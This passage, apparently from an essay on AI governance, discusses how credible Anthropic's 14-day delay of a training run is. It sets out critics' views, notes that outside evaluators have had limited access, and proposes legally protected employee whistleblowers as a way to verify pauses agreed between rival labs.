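Critics disagree about how much Anthropic's delay helped. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. Since the United States isn't many years ahead of China, he wants American companies to pause research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, thinks even Amodei's milder rules would mainly protect big companies that can afford to follow them.

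A more basic problem, according to Tech Trenches, is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Tech Trenches thinks there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. But Anthropic itself decides when its security is good enough and what counts as safety research rather than capabilities research during the 14-day wait. Investors don't seem to have thought the delay would cost much. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

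Outside evaluators are supposed to solve this, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have started giving them access. But Zvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

For now, the engineers who run the training are best placed to know whether a pause is real. They can see whether the chips are idle, whether researchers have moved the same work to another project, and whether "safety research" during a 14-day wait is making the next model more capable. A few employees at each company who were willing to report a broken promise, and legally protected if they did, could make an agreement between rivals easier to trust. That would take far fewer people than a walkout, and some could be quite junior.
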